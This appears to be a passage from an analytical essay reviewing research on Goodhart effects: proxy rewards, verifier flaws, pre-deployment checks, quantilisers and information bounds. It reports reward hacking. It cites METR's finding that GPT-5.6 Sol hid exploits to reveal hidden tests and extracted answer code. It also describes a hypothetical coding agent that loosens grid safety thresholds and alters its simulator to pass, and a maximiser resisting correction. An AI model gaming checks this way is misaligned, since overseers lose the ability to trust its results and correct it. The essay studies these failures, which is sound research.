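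The model also predicts that expected true reward plateaus instead of peaking. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's reward from the data, and optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward. Beyond about ln(*pM*) nats, extra pressure neither helps nor harms in this model. The concern that it may do damage comes from experiments with imperfect proxies.

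In similar experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from *M* of these pairs, with *M* between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy, the researchers measured the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln *M*) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0 per cent for ln *M*, 80.3 per cent for √*M* and 57.1 per cent for *M* itself. Fits remained above 94 per cent when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

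These results are good evidence that returns to labelling diminish steeply. They are weaker evidence for the square root, because √(ln *M*) and ln *M* are almost linear in each other over this range. The tests on the two larger proxies without noise did favour the square root, however. The fits are to the height of the peak, so they do not test whether the best KL budget grows like ln(*pM*).

The theorem also does not explain the growth. In the experiment, no response appeared in more than one pair. In the model, such data show only which response in each pair is better, and choosing a winner gains 0.56*σ* however many pairs there are. The real proxies kept improving because they learned features that good answers share, which the model rules out by assuming independent rewards.

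### Whether the turning point can be located in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot locate the turning point in advance. They start from the tail theorems, in which the outcome depends on the tail of the proxy's error, and say that a developer could know that tail only with a mathematical expression of the goal, which nobody has. Because the error can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves unconstrained, they think a thick tail is likely and harm is the plausible default for general-purpose systems. They want a principled limit on optimisation, set by stopping early with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

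The two groups assume very different amounts of knowledge. Aouad and colleagues assume normally distributed rewards and labels that come from the true objective, perhaps with random noise. If *p* is also known, calculating a budget is simple arithmetic. They acknowledge that the gold scores in their experiment were somewhat skewed. Maier and colleagues assume almost nothing about the goal, but they assume that theorems proved for particular distributions carry over to trained neural networks.

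Maier and colleagues conclude too quickly that nobody can locate the turning point because nobody can write down the goal. People can compare two summaries without being able to define a good one. A developer can therefore have people judge samples while the pressure is low, fit a curve and extrapolate, much as Gao and colleagues did. However, Gao and colleagues had an unlimited supply of gold scores, and they extrapolated within a single method on a smooth curve. An error that appears once in a billion outputs would not affect the early part of the curve. A developer with no estimate of the turning point also can't tell whether the proposed safety margin is large enough.

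Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the reward signal cannot give a developer evidence of true quality during training. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train reasoning models, in which an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each answer. Their verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Only its verdicts affect training, so the complete record of prompts, answers, verdicts and model parameters has the same distribution whether or not any accepted answers are wrong. No monitor that relies on this record alone can distinguish the two cases.

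The fraction of correct answers can therefore fall while acceptance rises. If acceptance rises from 60 to 80 per cent while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30 to 60 per cent, correct answers fall from 42 to 32 per cent of the total. In a small simulation, Moya and colleagues found that the turning point depended on the initial share of accepted answers that were wrong. When that share started at 10 per cent, correctness rose along with reward; at 30 per cent it rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout.

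The experimenters then trained a language model to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and a hint in each prompt made copying an easy way to pass. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent of all answers were correct. When the experimenters also checked the true correctness of a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct each update, 95.2 per cent of answers were correct. This result is a best case for auditing, because they had built the flaw into the task and their checks were always accurate.

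### Changing the quality of the verifier

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, varying only the AI verifier that judged its answers against a written rubric. The model received a reward for each rubric item the verifier judged satisfied. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83 per cent of medical items and 76 per cent of science items. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92 per cent of items in each subject.

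At each checkpoint, the experimenters calculated what share of the model's newly credited rubric items all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak verifier and stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters overexploited the weak verifier about as much as the model with 7 billion did, in line with Gao and colleagues' result on model size.

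When the panel judged answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong verifier. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content, so a verifier that applied them more accurately still left other qualities unrewarded, as the models of unmeasured effort would predict.

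Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same answers were without the rubric. This gap usually shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end. This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof, which rules out a guarantee but allows a signal that happens to work for particular tasks. Four runs are too few to establish how often this signal would fail.

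Researchers can also test a verifier before training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used software rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. Because there were only 124,416 possible cases, the experimenters could compute the right explanation exactly and compare it with the verdict of a deliberately flawed verifier. The *selection error* in the table is the probability, measured before training, that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. The true score starts at 0.731. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

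| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the stated decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |

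Citing every feature always satisfied the verifier that checked whether the cited features were enough. By the end, the model was citing about eight features where three mattered, and in the first run its explanations scored 0.940 under that verifier. With the verifier that checked only the decision, nearly every answer soon received full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no differences in reward to learn from.

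Verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as those that underrated them, because the model can learn to produce whatever the verifier overrates. Underrating good explanations mostly wastes training signal. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend a verifier that is too strict over one that is too lenient.

On a second software implementation, the features-are-enough verifier again caused damage in all ten runs, but the loss was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Five attempts to explain the difference failed. In one pair of runs, the better-trained starting model lost more (0.087 versus 0.017), which suggests that a model must be fairly competent before it can exploit the flaw. So the test before training could predict the kind of failure but not its size.

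### When the score depends on catching cheats

Verifiers of reasoning can fail without any tampering. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) distinguishes agents that overwrite tests from models that exploit what a verifier counts as correct. Moya and colleagues cite a case from that work in which models that were meant to infer a general rule instead listed the label of every example. The verifier accepted these answers because it checked only the labels.

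In June 2026, METR (2026) detected so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not use one of its main measurements, the model's *time horizon*. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

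| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The same runs of the same model gave estimates that differed by a factor of at least 24. Even the lowest estimate depends on how much cheating the evaluators caught, because they would have counted any they missed as success. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. It relied instead on benchmark results that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

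## How accurate a check before deployment must be

Even if training goes wrong, a developer can examine the finished agent and refuse to deploy it. Cross and colleagues ask how accurate that examination must be if the agent may later become arbitrarily powerful. Their check is better than any real one because it compares the agent's values with human values over every possible state of the world, but disastrous agents can still pass it.

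### One wrong rating

The simplest version has finitely many states, and humans and the agent each rate every state from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). An agent passes the check if its ratings differ from the human ones on at most a fraction *β* of states.

The deployed agent then acts as an *optimiser*, which turns an initial probability distribution over states into a new one. At power *k* = 0, it leaves the distribution unchanged. Raising *k* never lowers the agent's expected rating of the state, and as *k* grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states that the agent rates close to its maximum. The Boltzmann optimiser meets these conditions, as does one that jumps straight to a top-rated state.

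An agent's values are *η-catastrophic* if expected human value ends up at or below *η* as *k* grows without limit, for every optimiser and every initial distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability. They are *catastrophic* if *η* is the value of the worst state. The definition is demanding because values don't meet it if even one optimiser leaves expected human value above *η*. Cross, in *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, compares it to letting the researchers choose how the agent optimises.

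The paper's example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. If both trains turn, they crash.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is wrong about one state in four, so it passes if *β* is at least 1/4. Suppose that crashes start with a probability of 0.1 per cent, that the other three states are equally likely, and that the agent is a Boltzmann optimiser:

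| Power *k* | Probability of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.88 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 98.5% | 0.01 |

At first the agent does good, because it ranks the three safe states in the same order as people do. An operator who watched only the average outcome up to *k* = 20 would be pleased with the agent.

Theorem 4.1 covers any finite world in which humans consider no state perfect and are not indifferent between all states. If there are *N* states, a catastrophic agent can pass exactly when *β* is at least 1/*N*. One such agent agrees with humans about every state except the worst, which it rates 1. No other state has a rating of 1, so every optimiser eventually puts nearly all the probability on the worst state. This agent disagrees with humans about only one state out of *N*, so it passes if *β* is at least 1/*N*.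 If *β* is lower, an agent can't disagree about even one state, so only an agent with exactly human values passes.

A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so the permitted error rate would have to be below about one in a million. An evaluator who tried a million settings at random would have a 39 per cent chance of missing the one the agent gets wrong.

Railway engineers know which settings cause crashes and would test those first rather than testing at random. In the four-state example, once they have confirmed that the agent rates the crash correctly, one wrong rating can at worst make the agent send train 1 the slow way, for a value of 0.4. The theorem is about a check that treats all states as equally worth testing, so it doesn't show that a targeted check is as weak. But a targeted check needs evaluators who know which states are worst, and that is much easier to know for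 a junction than for everything a very capable AI system might do.

### Worlds with perfect states

The check seems to need less accuracy if humans consider some states perfect. If there are *P* such states and human ratings take at least three different values, then by Theorem 4.2 a catastrophic agent can pass only if *β* is at least (*P* + 1)/*N*. If the agent agrees about one perfect state, it gives that state the highest possible rating, and some optimiser will settle there. A catastrophic agent must therefore be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one. If 300 states out of 1,000 are perfect, the check can allow errors on up to 30 per cent of states and still exclude catastrophic agents.

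This result is reassuring mostly because of how "catastrophic" is defined. In a variant of the railway example, humans and the agent both assign a value of 1 to both trains going straight, but the agent also assigns 1 to the crash. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts from equal probabilities ends up with a 50 per cent chance of a crash, and another optimiser might choose the crash every time. The only reason the agent doesn't count as catastrophic is that a third optimiser would send both trains straight. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that values can fall outside their definition and still lead to bad results under some optimisers.

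### Continuous worlds

Their second framework describes the world by *n* continuous quantities, each between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Each value function is continuous and reaches both 0 and 1. The evaluators draw states from a sampling distribution with a probability density, and the agent passes if the chance of a disagreement larger than *α* is below *β*.

Theorem 5.1 states that a catastrophic agent can pass the check for any human values and any positive *α* and *β*, however small. The proof adds a thin spike to the human value function at its worst point, raising the agent's rating to 1. The agent's ratings everywhere else must stay below 1, so the proof trims the highest human values by less than *α*, which the check tolerates. It also trims the lowest values and adds a thin dip to 0, so that the agent's ratings still cover the full range. The spike and the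 dip can be so narrow that the evaluators land in them with probability below *β*, but an optimiser with unlimited power will still find the top of the spike.

Testing the worst point helps only a little. If it is the only worst point and the evaluators test nothing else, no agent that passes is fully catastrophic. But the spike can lie right beside that point, where human value is almost as low, so *η*-catastrophic agents remain for every *η* above zero.

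A thin spike takes a lot of power to find. In a finite version, suppose an agent rates a million states 0.9 and one disastrous state 1, and all are equally likely at the start. A Boltzmann optimiser reaches even odds of disaster at *k* = 138. With 10³⁰ ordinary states, it takes *k* = 691. The theorems describe the limit of unlimited power and do not estimate the power at which harm begins.

### The right attributes with the wrong trade-offs

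The third framework uses the attributes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The check guarantees that the agent's values, like human values, increase with every attribute. The agent's values are therefore the kind of proxy that Neth wanted theorists to study. The agent may still trade the attributes off at different rates than humans do.

The result depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible combinations where no attribute can rise without another falling. Theorem 6.1 applies when the feasible combinations are bounded. In that case, an *η*-catastrophic agent can pass the check if and only if some point on the frontier has a human value of *η* or less. An agent that wants more of every attribute always ends up on the frontier, and every point on the frontier is the agent's top choice under some set of trade-offs.

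One of the paper's examples is an agent that runs a restaurant and optimises for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. For some trade-offs, it will serve as many meals as it can and give up satisfaction entirely. How bad this is depends on how much people value each. Suppose the squares of meals and satisfaction can add up to at most 1. If human value is their sum, the best outcome is worth 1.41 and the meals-only outcome 1, a loss of 29 per cent. If satisfaction counts nine times as much as meals, the best outcome is worth 9.06 and the meals-only outcome still 1, a loss of 89 per cent.

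This check rules out outcomes that are worse in every respect than they need to be. A fully catastrophic agent is possible only if some feasible combination is neither better nor worse all round than any other. Cross and colleagues find neither this case nor its opposite very natural. In the opposite case, no harmful trade-off exists, as when the restaurant can maximise meals and satisfaction at once.

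A stricter check would rule out the worst agents in every framework. Suppose that the agent's rating is within *ε* of the human rating in every state. The agent then rates the best state by human standards no lower than the human maximum minus *ε*. The state it rates highest has at least that rating too, and the human rating of that state can be lower by at most another *ε*. With *ε* = 0.05, unlimited optimisation ends within 0.1 of the best possible value. Cross doubts that anyone could guarantee this, since the guarantee fails if the ratings differ by more than *ε* in even one small region. The paper instead suggests building agents that don't maximise.

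### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such design, the *quantiliser*. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. At *q* = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

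Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The quantilizer's safety guarantee depends on this lemma. Actions below the cut-off get a probability of zero. Those above it keep their relative proportions, and since together they make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution, each becomes 1/*q* times as likely. An action on the cut-off gets whatever probability is left, which is less than 1/*q* times its base probability.

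Suppose each action is a choice of state, and let *β* be the probability that a draw from the base distribution lands in a state that the agent values wrongly. Summing over those states shows that the quantiliser lands in one of them with a probability of at most *β*/*q*. For *β* = 0.001, this bound is 1 per cent at *q* = 0.1, 10 per cent at *q* = 0.01 and 100 per cent at *q* = 0.001, where it no longer guarantees anything. To see why it is 1 per cent at *q* = 0.1, consider a million draws from the base distribution, of which about 1,000 would land in wrongly valued states. Even if all of those ranked in the top tenth, they would make up only 1 per cent of its 100,000 draws.

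In the railway example, suppose the base distribution is the initial one, in which crashes occur 0.1 per cent of the time. The agent rates the crash above every other outcome, so the bound is exact. At *q* = 0.1, the agent crashes the trains 1 per cent of the time and otherwise sends both straight, which gives an expected human value of 0.89. At *q* = 0.01, the expected value is 0.81. The base distribution alone gives 0.67, and an unlimited maximiser gives zero.

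The same reasoning applies to the amount of harm, if harm is never negative. MIRI reports Taylor's result that a 0.1-quantiliser has at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times.

A limit on how much more likely each action can become is much stronger than a limit on KL divergence. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a policy with a tiny divergence made an extreme error a billion times as likely, whereas a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 could make it at most 100 times as likely.

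Best-of-*n* has a similar limit, since the chance that any of *n* draws is wrong is at most *nβ*. Drawing about 1/*q* outputs and keeping the best is therefore a simple way to approximate a quantiliser. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that this takes a lot of computing for a small gain. At *q* = 0.01, about a hundred draws give 6.6 bits of selection, and a developer might do better to train a larger model.

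### What the quantiliser bound leaves out

The *β* in this bound must be measured on the distribution that the quantiliser draws from. In the railway example, the agent is wrong about 25 per cent of states when all count equally, but only 0.1 per cent when they are weighted by the base distribution. The equal-weight figure can also be the lower of the two, so an agent that passes the check of Theorem 4.1 with *β* = 0.001 may be wrong about much more than 0.1 per cent of what it encounters.

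The share of wrongly valued states, *β*, can also rise after the check. If new track or a new timetable raises it from 0.1 to 2 per cent, the bound at *q* = 0.1 rises from 1 to 20 per cent, and nobody will know unless they measure *β* again.

Risk also accumulates with repeated use. With a 1 per cent risk per decision, the chance of at least one wrong result in 100 independent decisions is 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent at *q* = 0.1, the developer needs *β* to be about one in 100,000. The problem is worse when the harm comes from a combination of steps. An agent that picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Applying the quantiliser once to whole plans reduces the factor to 10, but the developer then needs a trustworthy distribution over whole plans. MIRI also lists poor behaviour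 in repeated games as a known weakness of the design.

An agent that makes one choice and sticks to it avoids this build-up. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and colleagues study an agent that chooses at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If 5 per cent of those states have corrupted rewards, the agent's average true reward is at least 95 per cent of the threshold.

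Another gap that Carey identifies concerns effects that the agent's utility function omits. Suppose that these effects cause an average harm of 0.01 under the base distribution. If they are never beneficial, a 0.1-quantiliser's average harm from them is at most 0.1. If they can also bring benefits of up to 0.1, that limit rises to 1.0. This is because hidden benefits in the 90 per cent of actions that the quantiliser discards may have offset serious hidden harm in the top tenth, keeping the base distribution's average harm low. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the guarantee no longer holds.

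Carey tested quantilisers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, with human play as the base distribution. In each, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent exploited a flawed reward. In pinball, for example, it trapped the ball between two bumpers to run up points. The quantilisers did better than that agent in all three tasks, but they were clearly better than plain imitation of the human players in only one, with *q* = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game, which wasn't the task where quantilisers did best.

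All this assumes a trustworthy base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random pick is very likely to be safe, but doesn't say where such a heap would come from. A language model trained on human writing is an obvious candidate, but *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that the model might write as a person who only thinks they are good, or as a deceptive AI that imitates a good and brilliant scientist. The smaller *q* is, the more likely the developer is to select an output like the deceptive AI's. One commenter on the post considers an unsafe base distribution a bigger problem than the loss of safety from selection. I agree, because *β*/*q* is no use to a developer who has badly underestimated *β*.

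### Whether training would produce such an agent

The theorems prove that a catastrophic agent can pass the check, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show training is likely to produce one. They call the spiked value function in the proof of Theorem 5.1 not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies to be well aligned when the check is strong.

Two agents can pass the same check and still differ in how likely they are to fail, because this depends on how their errors are distributed. Suppose there are a million states, humans rate none of them above 0.9, and each agent is wrong about 0.1 per cent of them. The first agent's 1,000 errors fall on random states, and each wrong rating is a random number between 0 and 1. About 100 of these ratings will exceed 0.9, so the state it rates highest is almost certainly a mistake. That state is in effect chosen at random,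 so unlimited optimisation has achieved nothing. The chance that it is the very worst state is only one in a million, so the agent is almost never catastrophic in the formal sense, but if most possible states of the world are terrible, the outcome is nearly as bad as a catastrophe. The second agent's 1,000 errors are all smaller than 0.05, so unlimited optimisation ends within 0.1 of the best state.

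Calculating a probability requires a prior distribution over the values that training might produce. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, so a natural choice is to treat simpler values as more likely. However, simplicity here is measured by the length of a program on a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer), and Cross and colleagues note that the choice of machine can make the probability of a given function as large or small as one likes. Cross suggests choosing a machine on which the simple functions are those that a real learning algorithm favours, but nobody has yet done this for this problem.

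Nobody appears to have published a reply to the paper since it came out in August 2026. An older essay, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, argues that values learned from data would probably be much less destructive than values somebody tried to write down. It compares leaving consciousness out of a list of values to leaving nostrils out of a description of a face, a mistake that modern systems trained on pictures of faces rarely make. This is a good reason to doubt that training would produce the spiked function. It is less reassuring about a maximiser, because a system that draws convincing faces most of the time may still give its highest score to an image that isn't a face.

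A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests how a check could fail in practice. If developers modify a system many times and keep the changes that do well on the same unreliable alignment tests, the resulting system may be misaligned. The author doesn't think this always happens. If it does, the check has become another proxy under optimisation pressure, and agents that pass it are no longer typical of what training would otherwise produce.

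Cross and colleagues think the possibility of a runaway matters even when its probability is unknown. They fear that a runaway could come without warning and that a maximiser might try to get around any attempt to correct it, so one failure could be permanent. They want methods that rule out such an outcome, however improbable. I find this convincing as a reason not to treat a passed check as proof of safety. It helps a developer much less in deciding whether to release a particular system, because every option carries some risk and the theorems don't quantify this one.

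## How much information about preferences a capable agent needs

Marklund and colleagues, unlike Cross and colleagues, assign probabilities to what the principal might want and to how the world might work, so they can calculate how well an agent does on average. They ask how much information about the principal's preferences an objective must contain before an agent can safely optimise it without limit. Under their assumptions, the objective may need millions of bits or far more, and an agent whose objective contains too little information does worse than one that acts with no information at all.

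### Outcomes, policies and rewards

In the model, an *outcome* is a full record of what happens. For a coding agent, it would include every future prompt, data file and test log. A *policy* is a complete plan of action, and the *environment* determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. The true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1, and the proxy reward gives every outcome a score. The agent knows the environment exactly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

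Mutual information measures how much knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. Suppose the principal describes their preferences in a message of *k* bits, and the agent constructs the proxy from it. The message has only 2^*k* possible values, so it can contain at most *k* bits of information about what the principal wants, and the agent can't add any by processing it. The mutual information is therefore at most *k* bits. If the message length can vary, the average can be slightly shorter, but a proxy with 1,000 bits of mutual information still requires an average message length of at least 989 bits.

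A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit of information. A principal who relies only on such comparisons therefore needs at least one comparison for each bit of information about preferences that the agent requires.

### Two baselines and a threshold

The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the principal's preferences. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. The robot would probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world about as good as it was.

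Suppose a superintelligent robot maximises a reward function that is an untrained network. It would pursue whatever outcomes happen to score highly, and these would probably look nothing like the world people know. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward from fully optimising an uninformed objective like this. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where this value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher.

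They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*†, which can lie anywhere from *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 up to *V*₀. *V*₀ is the contemporary value, *V̄* is the primordial value and *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. The definition is loose, because a threshold just below *V*₀ would make even a small loss count as a catastrophe.

One example in the paper is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. The contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it now. If the proxy rewards fewer outages and passing simulation tests, the agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes would make a catastrophic blackout much more likely. The company could rule out both changes once it had thought of them, but there may be too many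 others to list.

### The bound and why it holds

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. It also assumes that what the agent is able to bring about is independent of what the principal wants. If the agent then achieves an expected true reward of at least *V*†,

mutual information ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(*V*† ‖ *V̄* + *σ̄*/2).

An outcome's *attainability* is the probability that a capable agent could produce it on purpose, averaged over environments, and *p* is the highest attainability of any outcome. The other factor is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no variables:

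KL(*a* ‖ *b*) = *a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a case in which every outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0). Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and a policy chosen without information is safe 90 per cent of the time. The primordial value is then 0.001 and the contemporary value is 0.9. Let the threshold be 0.5.

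This is equivalent to sorting all outcomes at random into a million groups and then drawing one group to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. Since the principal must fix the proxy without knowing which group it will be, the proxy needs a good top choice in group after group. Raising the chance that a group's top choice is safe from 0.001 to 0.5 takes at least KL(0.5 ‖ 0.001), or 4.0 bits. Because the rewards are independent, information about one group is useless for the others, so the total is at least 4.0 million bits, or half a megabyte. Concentrating the information on a few groups doesn't help, because each further increase in a group's chance of safety takes more bits than the last. (The formula with *σ̄* gives a weaker bound of 2.0 million bits. When no reward is negative, the proof also works without *σ̄*.)

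| Chance that an outcome is attainable | Bits needed if one outcome in 1,000 is safe | Bits needed if one in a million is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 in a million | 4.0 million | 9.0 million |
| 1 in a billion | 4.0 billion | 9.0 billion |

Four million comparisons would be about 13 times the largest set in Aouad and colleagues' experiments. Making safe outcomes a thousand times rarer only about doubles the requirement, while making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain multiplies it by a thousand. Oddly, an agent with more power over the world therefore needs less information. For an agent that could bring about any outcome at will, the minimum in the middle column would be 4 bits.

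Marklund and colleagues' own estimate for the coding agent is much higher. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent would need a contingency plan with millions or billions of safe outcomes. But identifying a safe outcome can take far less information than specifying a particular one. If one in a thousand outcomes is safe, about 10 bits will identify a safe one, however long each record is. It would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2^(8 trillion) were safe. That is conceivable, since most possible strings of data are gibberish, but the model gives no way to estimate the fraction of outcomes that are safe.

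### Learning from similar outcomes

If rewards are independent, an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly relax the independence assumption in Theorem 2, where outcomes fall into known clusters. Rewards are the same within a cluster and independent across clusters. The bound keeps its form, but *p* becomes the attainability of the most attainable cluster.

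They doubt that this helps much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a cluster is attainable or none is, and the bound doesn't change. But if a cluster contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to 6 bits. Many things people want seem closer to this second case. The lights stay on in countless different histories, and a capable agent could usually bring about at least one of them. *But exactly how complex and fragile* compares learned values to a learned picture of a face, and in effect argues that what a system learns about some outcomes carries over to others.

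The idea that values take many bits to specify is older than the theorem. Yudkowsky argued in *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry last updated in 2016, that an AI would need a large amount of data in its preferences to do the right things without looking at humans again. One reply in the discussion of *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* is that specifying human values takes much less information if one already has a snapshot of the internet.

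This reply makes Marklund and colleagues' bound easier to meet but doesn't lower it, because the bound counts information about preferences from any source. A terabyte of text contains up to 8 trillion bits, 2,000 times the 4 billion in the table, though only some of those bits concern what people want. The developer still has to make the agent's objective depend on the right part of that text.

Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proves a different lower bound, this one on how much a group that includes humans and other agents must communicate to agree approximately on a set of objectives. Once there are enough agents or objectives, even unlimited computing power does not remove this communication overhead. Nayebi concludes that people must try to encode fewer values or prioritise among them.

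### Limiting capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent optimises it gently, a result they call *Goldilocks' law*. The agent starts from a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies and maximises *λ* times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from that distribution. The parameter *λ* is the optimisation pressure, and the solution is the Boltzmann optimiser again. A low *λ* limits how far the agent moves from its starting distribution. They describe this as a limit on capability, although the agent still knows the environment exactly.

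Theorem 3 shows that, however few bits the principal can supply, some proxy within that budget gives more than the contemporary value at some *λ* above zero. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many outcomes and policies and that the starting policies sometimes differ in true reward. The proof uses a proxy equal to *η* times the true reward plus independent normal noise. As *λ* rises from zero, expected true reward initially grows at a rate of *η* times the average variance of true reward among the starting policies. That rate is positive for any *η* above zero, and a small enough *η* keeps the proxy within the budget.

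The gain can be tiny, though. Suppose an agent can attain 1,000 outcomes, of which only one is safe. Most plans achieve nothing in particular, so 90 per cent of policies lead to the safe outcome, and the rest spread evenly over the other 999. With noise of standard deviation 1, the expected true reward is roughly:

| Pressure | Weak proxy (*η* = 0.1) | Good proxy (*η* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
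| The best *λ* | 0.9002 (at *λ* = 0.06) | 0.99 (at *λ* = 1.5) |
| Unlimited | 0.001 | 0.41 |

The better proxy supports about 25 times as much pressure and removes most of the remaining risk, but without a limit on pressure it still leads to disaster more than half the time. A developer who doesn't know *η* can't calculate the right *λ* from the theorem. In practice, developers limit pressure with a KL penalty or by stopping training early. Quantilisers are another way to limit it.

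### Which assumptions current training meets

Current training meets only some of the assumptions behind Marklund and colleagues' results, so their claim that the results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines" is too strong.

These models assume a fixed objective. This is roughly true within a single round of training, because developers usually don't change the reward model or verifier until the round ends.

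They also assume that the objective scores only outcomes. Reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer or a passed test nearly fits this assumption. Pretraining and imitation of human demonstrations don't, because they reward the agent for acting as people acted, and a KL penalty depends on the agent's behaviour as well as its results. In the simple case with a million groups, an objective that just rewarded the agent for following an untrained policy would achieve 0.9 with no information about preferences, so the 4 million bits are needed only because the objective scores outcomes alone.

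The proxy must also be conditionally independent of the environment given the true reward. This condition fails when people compare answers that a model has produced, because the principal then focuses on outcomes the agent can attain. If the principal in the simple case knew which group was attainable, about 10 bits would be enough to identify a safe outcome in it.

No current system has perfect knowledge of its environment or finds the best possible policy. The theorem describes a limit that AI systems may approach, and gives no estimate of how capable an agent must be before the danger begins.

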